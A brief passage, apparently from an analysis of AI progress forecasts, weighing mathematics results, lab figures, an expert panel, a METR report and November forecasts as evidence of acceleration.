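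The mathematics results are separate evidence that anyone can examine. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's figures are also separate evidence, and they suggest a smaller acceleration. The expert panel depends less on this small group, but it answered six months before the METR report came out. The November forecasts should probably count as one fairly strong piece of evidence, with a little extra weight for the forecasters' skill in judging it.
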